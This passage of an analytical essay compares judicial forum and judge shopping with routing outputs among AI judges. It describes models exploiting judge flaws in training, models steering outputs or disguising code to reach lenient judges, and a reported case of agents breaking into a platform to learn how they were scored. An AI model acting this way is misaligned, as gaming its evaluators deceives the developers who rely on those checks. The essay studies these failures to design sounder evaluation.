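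Colt argued that the choice of appeals court should depend on what the parties had actually litigated. The Supreme Court conceded that this might serve Congress's goals better, but it read the statute as making the choice depend on the complaint. That reading lets a court classify a case on the day it begins, and the classification doesn't change whenever a lawyer tries a new argument. The drawback is that an appeal about nine invalid patents belonged in a general court.

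### How parties push on the line

A plaintiff can't avoid the specialists by leaving out the word "patent," because a claim that cannot succeed without patent law is a patent claim however the plaintiff phrases it. But the plaintiff can choose which claims to bring and which theories to add. If only one claim involves patents, adding a single theory supporting that claim that doesn't need patent law can move the appeal to another court.

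Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Christianson*, worried that if judges looked only at the first complaint, an unscrupulous plaintiff could pick the appeals court by adding or dropping a patent claim later. He preferred to ask whether the parties had actually litigated a patent claim.

Changes to a complaint can also move a case between state and federal court. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Royal Canin U.S.A., Inc. v. Wullschleger* (2025) describes a plaintiff who sued in Missouri state court. The case moved to federal court because it included federal claims, which the plaintiff then deleted. According to SCOTUSblog's *Royal Canin U.S.A., Inc. v. Wullschleger*, all nine justices agreed that deleting the claims meant the case had to go back to state court.

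Defendants have less control, as the Supreme Court's *Holmes Group, Inc. v. Vornado Air Circulation Systems, Inc.* (2002) shows. Holmes had asked a federal court to declare that its products did not infringe Vornado's trade dress, the protected look of a product. Vornado answered with a counterclaim for patent infringement, which was compulsory, meaning that Vornado had to raise it in that case or lose it. Holmes won at trial, and Vornado appealed to the Federal Circuit, which took the case.

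The Supreme Court held that a counterclaim could not turn the dispute into a patent case. According to Wisconsin Law Journal (2002), the Court reasoned that counting counterclaims would let a defendant override the plaintiff's choice of a state court, greatly increase the number of cases defendants could remove, and make a clear rule harder to apply.

After *Holmes*, which court heard an appeal could depend on who sued first. If Vornado had filed first and claimed patent infringement, the appeal would have gone to the Federal Circuit. A company that expected a patent suit therefore had a reason to file a related claim before the patent owner did. *In Defense of Holmes v. Vornado* (Sitwala, 2004) defended the decision against commentators who said it encouraged forum shopping in patent law.

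Congress changed the rule in 2011, when Section 19 of the America Invents Act extended the Federal Circuit's jurisdiction to compulsory patent counterclaims (*Xitronix Corporation v. KLA-Tencor Corporation*, Fed. Cir. 2019). Either side's patent claims can now send a case to the specialists, so a plaintiff can no longer keep a patent dispute from them merely by filing first. The drawback is that a court has to read two documents instead of one.

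### Two courts that each refuse the case

Two courts can apply the same rule to the same complaint and disagree about which of them should hear the case. In *Christianson*, Colt first appealed to the Federal Circuit, which transferred the case to the Seventh Circuit, a regional appeals court. The Seventh Circuit called the transfer "clearly wrong" and sent the case back. The Federal Circuit called the return "clearly wrong" too, but decided the appeal anyway in the "interest of justice." By then the dispute had lasted two years. The Supreme Court threw out the Federal Circuit's decision and sent the appeal to the Seventh Circuit, because a court without jurisdiction may not decide a case, even to spare the parties more trouble.

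To prevent a repeat, the justices told appeals courts to treat a transfer like any other earlier ruling in a case, which later judges rarely reopen. If the receiving court finds the transfer plausible, it must accept jurisdiction and decide the appeal. A close question has no clearly correct answer, so a second opinion seldom justifies the delay. In an early case under this rule, reported by Justia, the Federal Circuit kept a case that the Fifth Circuit had transferred because Doko, the litigant who objected, had shown only that the question was close.

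*Xitronix v. KLA-Tencor* was a harder case. Both companies made equipment for inspecting semiconductor wafers. Xitronix claimed that KLA had monopolized the market with a patent obtained by defrauding the Patent Office. Lawyers call this a Walker Process claim, after a 1965 Supreme Court decision. It falls under antitrust law, but the plaintiff has to show that the patent owner deceived the examiner about something that mattered in deciding whether to grant the patent.

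The trial judge ruled for KLA, and Xitronix appealed to the Federal Circuit, which both companies believed was the right court. The panel disagreed in *Xitronix Corp. v. KLA-Tencor Corp.* (Moore, 2018) and transferred the case to the Fifth Circuit. The companies' agreement did not matter, because parties cannot waive the limits on which subjects a court may hear. The full Federal Circuit voted ten to two against reconsidering the decision. By then Xitronix had changed its mind and supported the transfer.

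The disagreement centered on *Gunn v. Minton*, a 2013 decision in which the Supreme Court let a state court hear a malpractice suit against a patent lawyer. The Court found that the patent question in the suit was hypothetical and mattered little to the federal system as a whole. Moore's panel applied the same test to Xitronix's appeal and reasoned that the result would affect only the companies and patent in that case.

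Higginson (2019), in *Xitronix Corporation v. KLA-Tencor Corporation*, found the transfer implausible and sent the case back. KLA's patent was still in force, and a finding of fraud would effectively prevent KLA from enforcing it against anyone. The Fifth Circuit might also have to rule on what patent lawyers must tell the Patent Office, and Higginson warned that conflicting rulings on this could encourage forum shopping. Higginson also doubted that *Gunn* applied, because its test protects the balance between state and federal courts and both courts here were federal.

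In March 2019, the Federal Circuit rejected much of this reasoning but accepted the case because the conclusion was "not implausible." The two courts had spent 13 months deciding which of them should hear the appeal, and the Federal Circuit still had to schedule a new oral argument.

The plausibility rule ended the dispute without settling where such claims belong. The law firm blog Federal Circuitry describes a later Walker Process case, *Chandler*, brought by plaintiffs from the Fifth Circuit's region. The Federal Circuit again transferred the appeal, but this time the Fifth Circuit kept it, stressing that the claim differed from Xitronix's. Two similar claims from one region therefore went to different courts. A deferential rule limits how often a case moves, but it also leaves the first court's classification in place when it is plausible but wrong.

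### How many stray cases can a specialist absorb?

Suppose a specialist is right on 90 percent of the cases in its own field and 60 percent of all others, while a generalist is right on 78 percent of both kinds. If a share p of the cases sent to the specialist belongs there, the specialist's accuracy on everything it receives is

0.90p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.60 + 0.30p.

Routing improves accuracy only if more than 60 percent of the cases sent to the specialist belong there, because only then is the specialist right on more than 78 percent of them. If 80 percent belong there, the specialist is right on 84 percent. If only 50 percent do, it is right on 75 percent, and the system would do better without it.

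For any pair of judges, the break-even share is (g − o) / (s − o), where g is the generalist's accuracy, and s and o are the specialist's accuracy inside and outside its field. Raising the generalist's accuracy from 78 to 84 percent, for example, raises the break-even share from 60 to 80 percent.

As with the mathematics judge, the target is harder to meet when the specialty is rare. If 40 percent of all cases belong to the specialty, a router that finds 90 percent of them can wrongly send up to 40 percent of the other cases and still meet the target. If only 10 percent belong, it can wrongly send less than 7 percent of the others.

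The calculation so far treats misrouting as accidental. If 100 cases go to the specialist and 80 of them belong there, the specialist gets 84 right and the generalist would have got 78 right, so the gain is six. Each additional case that doesn't belong there reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.18 on average, so about 33 of them would cancel the gain. Someone who steers cases deliberately would pick those that the specialist tends to get wrong. If the specialist is right on only 30 percent of the steered cases, and the generalist would still have been right on 78 percent, 13 steered cases would be enough to cancel the gain.

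### What can a router read?

A router must choose a judge using information available before it calls one. If the choice depended on the specialist's verdict, routing would save no computation, and whoever set the routing rule could keep whichever verdict they preferred.

The true label cannot serve as a route key either, because a system that already had the correct verdict on an output would not need a judge. It is easy to route on the label by mistake in testing, where labels are available. People have marked which responses in the JailbreakBench data are unsafe, but a new response has no such mark. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the human marks only for analysis and route on the output of an existing safety classifier. Their rule also permits routing on information recorded in advance, verifier results, and disagreement among judges that the system has already called.

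These keys differ in how easily the author of an output can influence them:

| Route key | Where it comes from | Can the author of the output change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type or difficulty of the task | User, developer or benchmark | Only if the author also describes the task |
| Name of the model that wrote the output | System log | Only with access to the log |
| Length, format or self-chosen label | The output | Yes, directly |
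| Topic or risk, as a classifier reads it | The output's text | Yes, by rewording |
| Result of running a test | The output's behavior | Yes, but only by changing what the output does |
| Disagreement among earlier judges | Verdicts on the output | Yes, by writing to suit some of the judges |

The last column is inferred from where each key originates, and it suggests that AI systems have one advantage over courts. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff, who wants to win, gives the first description of the dispute. An AI system usually receives its task from a user or developer before the model has written anything, so the model can't influence a key fixed by the task. The advantage disappears when an agent divides a job into parts and describes each part itself, because the agent is then in the plaintiff's position.

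Routing keys fixed by the task can also miss what the output contains. A request for a market report may produce several pages of code, which a code verifier should check. Colt made the same objection to the Supreme Court's rule, since Christianson had filed an antitrust case and then litigated patents.

A developer can combine the two kinds of key by having the task set the default judge and letting features of the output add judges but never remove one. If the system accepts an output only when every judge accepts it, the author cannot get a more lenient evaluation than the default by changing those features. An author could still disguise code to avoid the extra judge. Courts handle disguised claims by looking at what a claim requires, whatever the plaintiff calls it. An AI system could likewise scan the whole output for code instead of relying on a label or file name.

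### Models trained against an AI judge

Two experiments from late 2026 show how a judge's weaknesses affect training. For *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (October 2026), Wang trained two small language models on grade-school math problems. The reward came from an AI judge that did not change during training and was given the problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer. Wang tested 12 model-judge pairings and set each judge's threshold to initially accept 80 percent of correct answers.

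The judges accepted between 16 and 56 percent of wrong answers at the start, depending on the pairing, and between 47 and 99 percent late in training. No pairing gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy on new math problems, averaged over repeated runs, and one fell from 33 to 2 percent. As a control, Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead. The larger model then gained 5.4 points, so the judge had held it back. The smaller model showed no clear gain even then.

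Judges with more initial skill tended to show a smaller eventual rise in wrong acceptances. Wang measured skill as the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The correlation between initial skill and the rise was −0.69, although with 12 pairings the 95 percent interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14. Within a model family, larger judges did better, but judges of about the same size from different families varied widely.

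In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. A flaw here means a kind of worthless answer that the judge sometimes accepts. Their model almost never produced such answers on its own, so in 33 of the 36 main runs they first trained it to produce 14 kinds at low, fixed rates. They then trained it on math problems against one of seven judges, each of which could compare the model's answers with the correct ones. They counted a flaw as exploited if the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs.

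The prediction multiplies two rates measured before training: how often the model produces a flaw and how often the judge accepts it. The model wrote 256 answers per training step, so a flaw that it produced 4 percent of the time and the judge accepted half the time would earn about five rewards per step. In all 12 runs, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploited flaw in six of those runs, and the model's production rate alone did so in two. In six further runs with only two planted flaws, the product predicted it every time.

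All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, so an accepted answer counts for more when the judge rejects most of the group. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted one has a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of answers on hard problems, which gives each accepted answer a weight of 1.87. On easy problems they accepted about 64 percent, which gives a weight of 0.70. A worthless answer that the judges accept therefore counts most on problems the model rarely solves legitimately.

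Blocking a single flaw gave little protection. In two repeated runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw the model had exploited first, but the model exploited another only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

The two studies tested different kinds of judges, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether accurate judges are safer. Lyu and colleagues' judges had the correct answers to compare against, and nearly all scored well on ordinary answers. One was 97.9 percent accurate on ordinary answers, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A related judge with 93.3 percent accuracy was exploited in only one. Accuracy on ordinary answers was therefore a poor guide to how these judges would handle the unusual answers that training can make common. Wang's judges had no correct answers to compare against and differed much more in basic skill. Developers should test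 a candidate judge on wrong answers that their own model tends to produce, including rare ones.

Neither experiment had a router, and each model faced one judge throughout a run, so the results do not show a model learning to steer its own routing. They do make it plausible, because a router can change how often a flaw is rewarded. Suppose a model produces a flaw in 2 percent of the 256 answers it gives at each step, and a strict judge accepts the flaw 5 percent of the time while a lenient one accepts it 60 percent of the time. Those answers earn about 0.3 rewards per step if the router sends them to the strict judge and 3.1 if it sends them to the lenient one. In the main runs, the model exploited no flaw that started below 1.92 rewards per step. That level would differ in another system, but the routing rule alone could raise a flaw's reward enough for a model to exploit it.

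Researchers could test this directly by training the same model twice with the same two judges. In one run, a router would choose the judge by some feature of the answer, and in the other, a lottery would. If the feature became much more common only with the router, the model would have learned to steer its answers to a particular judge. An agent that could work out the routing rule could do this without such training. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

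### Declining, falling back and checking the route

A developer can let the specialist decline a case before giving a verdict, unlike escalation, which follows a verdict. Suppose only 50 of the 100 outputs sent to the specialist belong there, so that its accuracy is 75 percent. Suppose it then declines 35 of the 50 that don't belong and, by mistake, 5 of the 50 that do. On average, the specialist gets 49.5 of the remaining 60 right, and the generalist gets 31.2 of the 40 declined outputs right. Together they get 80.7 percent right, which is more than either judge would alone. The benefit depends on how well the specialist identifies cases outside its field, and a developer should measure that separately from its accuracy.

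Courts that can refuse cases need a rule like *Christianson*'s to keep from passing a case back and forth. An AI system can use a simpler rule, in which the specialist may decline a case once and the generalist must then decide it. The Federal Circuit tried to end the earlier dispute by deciding the appeal itself, but it had no power to do so because Congress limits which cases it may hear. A general AI judge has no such legal limit, so it can always decide a case the specialist declines.

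A declined output should go to the generalist with its original route key on record, and its author should not be able to revise it first. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model proposes changes to a set of instructions and another grades the proposals. After a rejection, the first model receives the reasons and can try again, up to three times. Wahi warns that these retries can teach the first model to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task.

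Wahi's system also prevents any component from both proposing a change and applying it, and a fixed mechanical check can overrule the AI grader's approval. The equivalent in a routing system would be to prevent the model that writes an output from setting that output's route key. Wahi's evidence is a field report on ten fairly small sets of tests, so it is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how much each safeguard helps.

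A generalist is also the natural choice when the router is unsure. If the router estimates the probability that an output belongs in the specialist's field, the developer can use the break-even share as the threshold. In the earlier example, outputs with an estimate above 60 percent would go to the specialist and the rest to the generalist. A higher threshold would give some protection against authors who can influence the estimate. Zhu and colleagues' method offers more protection, because its general panel evaluates every output and specialists only join it. A routing mistake can then add an unhelpful verdict or omit a useful one, but it cannot make the wrong specialist the only judge.

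None of this measures how often the router is right. To estimate that, a reviewer could take a random sample of the outputs sent to the specialist and decide where each one belonged from the task and output, without seeing the route key. If 140 of 200 belonged with the specialist, the 95 percent interval would be about 64 to 76 percent, comfortably above break-even. If 35 of 50 did, the same share, the interval would be about 57 to 83 percent, and the specialist might still be doing more harm than good.

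The reviewer should also sample the other routes, because an output that was routed away from a strict specialist won't be in that specialist's queue. During training, the developer can track the share of outputs that goes to each judge. If the most lenient judge receives a growing share while the mix of tasks stays the same, the model may be drifting toward features that route its answers to that judge. The developer could then switch to a routing key fixed by the task and see whether the drift stops.

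## Does random assignment stop judge shopping?

An author can steer an output toward a lenient judge only if something about the output affects which judge receives it. Random assignment removes that effect. If the draw doesn't depend on the wording of a complaint or the label on a file, changing them doesn't improve anyone's chance of getting a lenient judge.

Random assignment leaves the differences between judges in place. Suppose three judges apply the same standard but differ in strictness, so that they accept 30, 50 and 70 percent of cases. The strongest 30 percent of cases pass with any judge, and the weakest 30 percent fail with any judge. The other 40 percent pass with only one or two of the three, so a lottery decides their outcome by luck. Hasday (2000), in *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice*, objected that winning in the federal appeals courts depends too much on which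 judges a party happens to draw. A lottery gives everyone the same odds beforehand, but similar cases will get similar results only if the judges differ less.

Random assignment also makes it easier to compare judges. Each judge receives a similar mix of strong and weak cases, so a large gap between their results is evidence that they judge differently. When plaintiffs choose the court, the gap may come from differences in the cases.

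### The Waco order

In July 2022, the Western District of Texas began randomly assigning each new Waco patent case to one of its twelve active judges. Alan Albright, who had received nearly all of these cases, should have received about 8 percent. The law firm Goodwin counted 403 patent cases filed in Waco from August 2022 through February 2023, of which Albright received 199, or 49 percent.

Most of the excess came through an exception for related cases. Courts commonly send these to one judge so that two judges don't have to study the same dispute. In West Texas, a new suit could go to the judge who already had a case from the same patent owner on the same patent. After nearly four years of Waco filings, that judge was usually Albright. In October 2022 alone, Cedar Lane Technologies filed 18 suits, and Albright received all of them.

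*Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) separated related cases from the rest using docket entries, which often record how the court picked the judge. Albright received an average of 11 percent of the unrelated cases, close to an even share, since the pool had shrunk to ten judges by May 2023. Related cases could have explained the whole excess in his share of filings, though Goodwin doubted that they did. If Albright received every related case and 11 percent of the others, related cases would need to be about 43 percent of filings for his total share to reach 49 percent.

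The exception lasted. Albright's share dropped to 14 percent in March 2023 but was 48 percent in the second quarter of 2024, according to *Judge Albright Still Sees Most of Waco's Patent Cases* (2024) by RPX, a company that tracks patent litigation. In May 2024 the district's chief judge, Alia Moses, tightened the rule. Parties who want to combine related patent cases now have to give their reasons in a motion to the judge who would lose the case.

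The order also discouraged new suits. Ganglmair and colleagues compared the Western District with other districts and estimated that its monthly filings fell by 71 percent, from 76 to 22. That probably overstates the decline, because the two figures seem to cover different sets of suits. Goodwin's count of all Waco patent cases before the order averages 77 a month, so the 76 appears to include related suits, while the 22 excludes them. When all suits are included, Waco filings fell by 25 percent in the order's first seven months, from 540 to 403. Patent filings nationwide fell by about 10 percent over nearly the same period.

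Ganglmair and colleagues explain the response with a model of where patent owners file. In simplified form, an owner who has a worthwhile case files in Waco if

p × A ≥ B − k,

where p is the chance of drawing Albright, A is what his procedures are worth to the owner because they make it harder to invalidate the patent, B is the extra money the owner could expect from suing in the best court elsewhere, and k is the cost of moving there. Suppose A is $450,000 and B − k is $100,000. An owner who is certain to get Albright files in Waco. When p is 11 percent, the advantage shrinks to about $50,000 and the owner sues elsewhere. For anyone with an earlier case before Albright, the related-case rule brought p back to nearly 1, so the order changed very little.

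Most of the patent owners who had been suing in Waco stopped filing new cases there, especially companies that own patents but make no products. Owners of relatively valuable patents that might not survive a challenge were also more likely than others to leave, which fits the model because they had the most to lose from a less protective judge.

The lottery also allowed a fair comparison between Albright and the other judges. Among randomly assigned cases, Albright's had earlier trial dates. Defendants in those cases were less likely to ask for a pause while the Patent Office reviewed the patent, and less likely to argue that the invention was ineligible for a patent. Patent owners' choice of judge can't explain these differences, since the court assigned the cases by lot. But the comparison rests on only about 36 cases (11 percent of 22 filings a month over 15 months). Helmers and Love also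 had funding from a trade association for technology companies, which are frequent defendants in patent suits. The estimates come from a 2024 draft of the study later published as *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026).

### Where the patent owners went

The order applied to only one kind of case in one division. David Counts, the only judge in the same district's Midland-Odessa division, adopted a case management order similar to Albright's. By the third quarter of 2025 he ranked second in the country for patent cases, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Stayed on Top in Q3* (2025). This shift took time, as Ganglmair and colleagues had found no movement from Waco to the district's other divisions in filing data that end in October 2023.

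Other patent owners left the district. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) describes them flooding another Texas court that was already among the nation's busiest. In East Texas, Rodney Gilstrap received 19 percent of all new US patent litigation in 2025, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026). Albright received just over 130 patent cases in the year to April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright's Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026) reports that three judges in other single-judge divisions in Texas each received more.

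At his peak, Albright had about a quarter of the country's new patent suits, so today's largest docket is somewhat smaller than his was. After the order, plaintiffs could no longer be nearly certain of getting Albright in a new dispute, but they could still find another court where they could predict the judge.

### The 2024 policy

Plaintiffs challenging government policies have used single-judge divisions in the same way, and *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) treats judge shopping in both fields as one phenomenon. In *The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions*, Vladeck counted at least 29 suits that Texas filed against Biden administration policies in federal courts within the state in just over two years. The state filed eight in Victoria and seven in Amarillo, but none in Austin, where its attorney general is based, or in Houston, Dallas, San Antonio or El Paso.

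In March 2024 the Judicial Conference adopted a policy of randomly assigning judges from across the district in civil suits that seek to block or require state or federal government action. According to U.S. Courts, the inquiry behind the policy began with senators' complaints about patent cases. But the policy does not cover an ordinary patent suit between two companies, so even full compliance would not have changed Counts's and Gilstrap's patent dockets.

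Critics immediately argued that the policy conflicted with the federal statute that leaves case assignment to each district court. Within days, the Conference's committee released guidance describing the policy as a recommendation, according to ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*. Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, had already written to about a dozen chief judges, advising them to ignore the policy. Senator Thom Tillis, who had complained about Waco in 2021, also signed the letter. James Ho, a federal appeals judge, accused the policy's supporters of bending the rules to favor one political viewpoint.

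Moses objected that the Western District of Texas covers 93,000 square miles and that the next courthouse can be more than a day's drive away. Jeffrey Sutton, an appeals judge who chaired the Conference's executive committee, suggested holding some proceedings online. The committee that proposed the policy also reasoned that a nearby courtroom matters less when a ruling could affect a whole state or the country. Distance is a real problem, but Moses's own district was already assigning Waco patent cases to judges from across that area.

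The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined to change its rules that same month. In September 2026 it was still assigning cases by division, and the Justice Department was increasingly filing there too, as the journalist Mattathias Schwartz told KERA News.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court tried to reduce the reward for choosing a judge by holding that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. In the Waco model, this lowers A, the value of getting the preferred judge, while the Judicial Conference's policy lowers p, the chance of getting that judge.

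Neither the policy nor the *CASA* decision seems to have worked so far, though the evidence is limited. Daniel Klerman and Alex Klerman reached this conclusion by studying suits over immigration policy under the Biden and Trump administrations. According to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for courts, but only conservative plaintiffs shopped for individual judges. A voluntary policy cannot lower p in a district that declines it. *CASA* left class actions available and did not decide whether a judge can set aside a federal regulation for everyone, so the value of a favorable judge may still be high.

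Klerman and Klerman recommend drawing judges from the whole country in cases of national importance. A district-wide draw would still let plaintiffs choose among districts. Suppose there are 94 districts with seven judges each, and the judges' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. If lenient judges are spread randomly across districts, the most lenient judge in the country should be about 31 points above average, and the most lenient district about 9 points above. District-wide draws would remove most of the gain from judge shopping. They would remove less in practice, because judges in the same district often resemble one another.

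The Fair Courts Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2023, would instead have limited any judge's chance of receiving a particular case to 25 percent. In the Waco model, that leaves a quarter of the advantage of filing in the preferred judge's court, which may still be enough reason to file there when the outcome affects the whole country.

### Draws that were not random

A court can depart from randomness even if nobody is trying to influence the result. Scholars had long assumed that federal appeals courts form their three-judge panels at random. Levy and Chilton tested this assumption in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2015), using 10,364 panels that heard arguments in the twelve regional circuits between September 2008 and August 2013. For each circuit, they had a program form the same number of panels at random, with each judge's chance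 of selection based on how often that judge had sat. They repeated this 100,000 times and compared the number of Republican appointees on the real and simulated panels.

Four circuits differed from the simulations at the 10 percent significance level. With twelve circuits, chance alone should produce about one such result, and the probability of four or more is below 3 percent. The evidence was strongest in the Ninth Circuit, which had 505 panels with no Republican appointee, compared with 442 in the average simulation. It had 900 panels with exactly one, compared with 999. The results for the other three circuits would not be convincing on their own.

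Some courts draw three judges once and have them sit together for several days. Levy and Chilton's main analysis counts each session as a separate panel, which can make the evidence of nonrandomness look stronger than it is. They still found signs of it when they counted all the days a panel sat together as one panel. They do not suspect manipulation, because courts have to work around vacations, conflicts of interest and the schedules of semi-retired judges. Levy argues in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* that courts can have valid reasons to depart from randomness.

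Software can also depart from random assignment for ordinary reasons. If one AI judge is slow, for example, a router might send the longest outputs to a faster one. A developer can check for this by comparing the length, topic and source of the outputs each judge received with the results of a simulated lottery.

### A judge fixed in advance

Germany limits discretion over assignments without a lottery. Its constitution gives everyone a right to their "lawful judge," meaning the judge assigned under general rules set before the case arrived. Kern (2025), in *Lawful Judge and Efficiency in Case Assignment*, explains that every court must adopt an assignment plan before each calendar year. The plan may sort cases by subject, filing date, the defendant's address or the first letter of the defendant's surname.

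Such a plan can accommodate specialists, for instance by sending all medical malpractice cases to the same judges. It can also balance workloads. The Court of Appeals in Karlsruhe counts an ordinary appeal as 60 points, a medical malpractice appeal as 90 and an intellectual property appeal as 120, and it assigns new cases according to how many points each panel already has.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 16 January 2017* shows how strictly Germany applies the principle. In November 2014 a criminal division in Rostock had too many cases, so the Rostock court created a second one. The new division would take every case that had arrived since August 1, unless the old division opened the main proceedings by November 24. The Rostock court adopted this rule on November 19, so the old division had several days to keep a case by opening it or give it away by waiting.

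The new division convicted several defendants in a tax evasion case, and they complained that it was not their lawful judge. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed. An assignment plan must identify the judge "blindly", and this one depended on what the judges did, so the court did not need proof that anyone had manipulated the assignment.

A published plan mainly restrains the people who run the court, and is less of a restraint on a plaintiff who can read it. Kern reports that German lawyers try to get or avoid particular judges wherever the law lets them, and that opposing lawyers sometimes cooperate to avoid a judge.

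An AI developer that fixed its assignment rule before generating any outputs could not choose a judge after seeing the verdicts. But a model in training could still drift toward features that lead to a lenient judge. To guard against both, the developer could fix the pool of judges and the drawing procedure in advance, and then draw judges at random.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Albright's salary did not depend on the parties. Random assignment alone may accomplish much less when evaluators get their income from the people they evaluate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. Many industrial plants there had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average,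 although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The study covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, which the researchers selected at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
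- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit, often just below it. The changes made auditors 80 percent less likely to do this. Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

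The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needs the others to work. Without rechecks, a plant could pay its randomly assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would continue to attract business despite the rechecks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the tests would still have a reason to skip them.

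A company that sells evaluations needs the work, even though its AI judge does not. If developers had to draw their evaluation company by lot but could still negotiate its fee and offer it other contracts, the company would still have a reason to configure a lenient judge. The Gujarat results suggest combining random assignment with a fixed fee from a common fund and with expert rechecks of a random sample, although nobody has run the equivalent experiment with AI evaluators.

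### All judges, or only the qualified ones?

Spreading Waco's patent cases across the district meant that an expert judge heard fewer of them. Ganglmair and colleagues say that this led to slower decisions by judges who have less specialized knowledge but may be less biased. An AI developer faces the same trade-off when assigning outputs to judges, and can measure it.

Suppose a developer has ten AI judges. Three specialize in code and are right on 90 percent of code outputs, while the other seven are right on 78 percent.

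| Pool for code outputs | Average accuracy | Chance of drawing a given judge in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| All ten judges | 81.6% | 10% |
| The three specialists | 90% | 33% |
| One specialist | 90% | 100% |

Drawing at random from all ten judges lowers accuracy by 8.4 points. Drawing from only the three specialists avoids that loss and still prevents anyone from choosing among them. With only one specialist, assignment is no longer random, and the system becomes a single-judge division. The Patent Pilot Program did something similar to drawing among specialists when it reassigned patent cases at random among judges who had volunteered for them.

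An author can tailor an output more easily to a pool of three known judges than to a pool of ten. Even if every draw is fair, a developer who can add or remove judges after seeing their verdicts controls part of the result, so the tests for admitting judges should be set before anyone sees the verdicts.

Randomly assigning a judge within a specialty can still let a model influence the choice of specialty, much as random assignment within a district lets a plaintiff choose the district. Suppose the code judges wrongly accept 5 percent of bad outputs on average and the prose judges 25 percent. A model that can disguise a bad code output as prose makes it five times as likely to pass, even though both draws are random. The developer can reduce this advantage by choosing the specialty based on the task, or by setting the judges' thresholds so that the pools have similar rates of false acceptance.

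### Exceptions and second draws

Random assignment needs a rule for resubmitted cases. If each submission goes to a newly drawn judge, an author can keep trying until one accepts. An answer that only one of three judges would accept has a 33 percent chance of passing on the first try, 56 percent within two tries and 70 percent within three.

The kind of rule that sent related cases to Albright can stop a plaintiff from dropping a suit after an unlucky draw and filing it again, because the refiled case goes back to its first judge. The rule caused trouble in Waco largely because plaintiffs had chosen the first judge themselves. Even when the first judge is drawn at random, a company with 18 possible suits could file one, see which judge it gets, and file the other 17 only if it likes that judge.

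An AI system could apply the same rule by storing the judge's name with the task, so that a revised answer goes back to the same judge. The author might then learn what satisfies that judge, a danger Wahi identified in systems that allow retries. To prevent this, a developer could require a second judge from the rest of the pool to approve any answer that passed only on a retry. A revised answer that suits only one of the three judges would then always fail, but some good revised answers would fail too because they would need two approvals.

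Technical exceptions can also allow judge shopping. If the router draws again whenever a judge takes too long, an agent might get a new judge by making its output very long. The Rostock plan had a similar defect, since someone's conduct after the case arrived could change who heard it. A safer rule would keep the case with the first judge and allow more time, or send every case that times out to the strictest judge available.

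### Training against a random mix

When training compares several answers to the same problem, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, drawing a separate judge for each answer can make one answer look better only because its judge was lenient. Drawing one judge per problem to evaluate all the answers removes this noise, and the model still can't predict which judge it will get.

A lottery also changes which flaws training rewards. Over many draws, a flaw earns reward at the average rate at which the judges in the pool accept it. Suppose again that a model produces a flaw in 2 percent of its answers, and that a lenient judge accepts the flaw 60 percent of the time, so it earns 3.1 rewards per step. If the pool also contains four judges that accept it only 5 percent of the time, the average acceptance rate is 16 percent and the flaw earns about 0.8 rewards per step.

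That reduction could be enough to stop the flaw from taking hold, since no flaw that began below 1.92 rewards per step did so in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. Random assignment protects less if the model produces the flaw more often. At 5 percent of answers, the same flaw would still earn about 2.0 rewards per step.

If all five judges accept the flaw 60 percent of the time, random assignment makes no difference. The flaw earns 3.1 rewards per step whichever judge the system picks, and training makes it more common. Such shared weaknesses are plausible, given how closely the judges in the Arena comparisons agreed.

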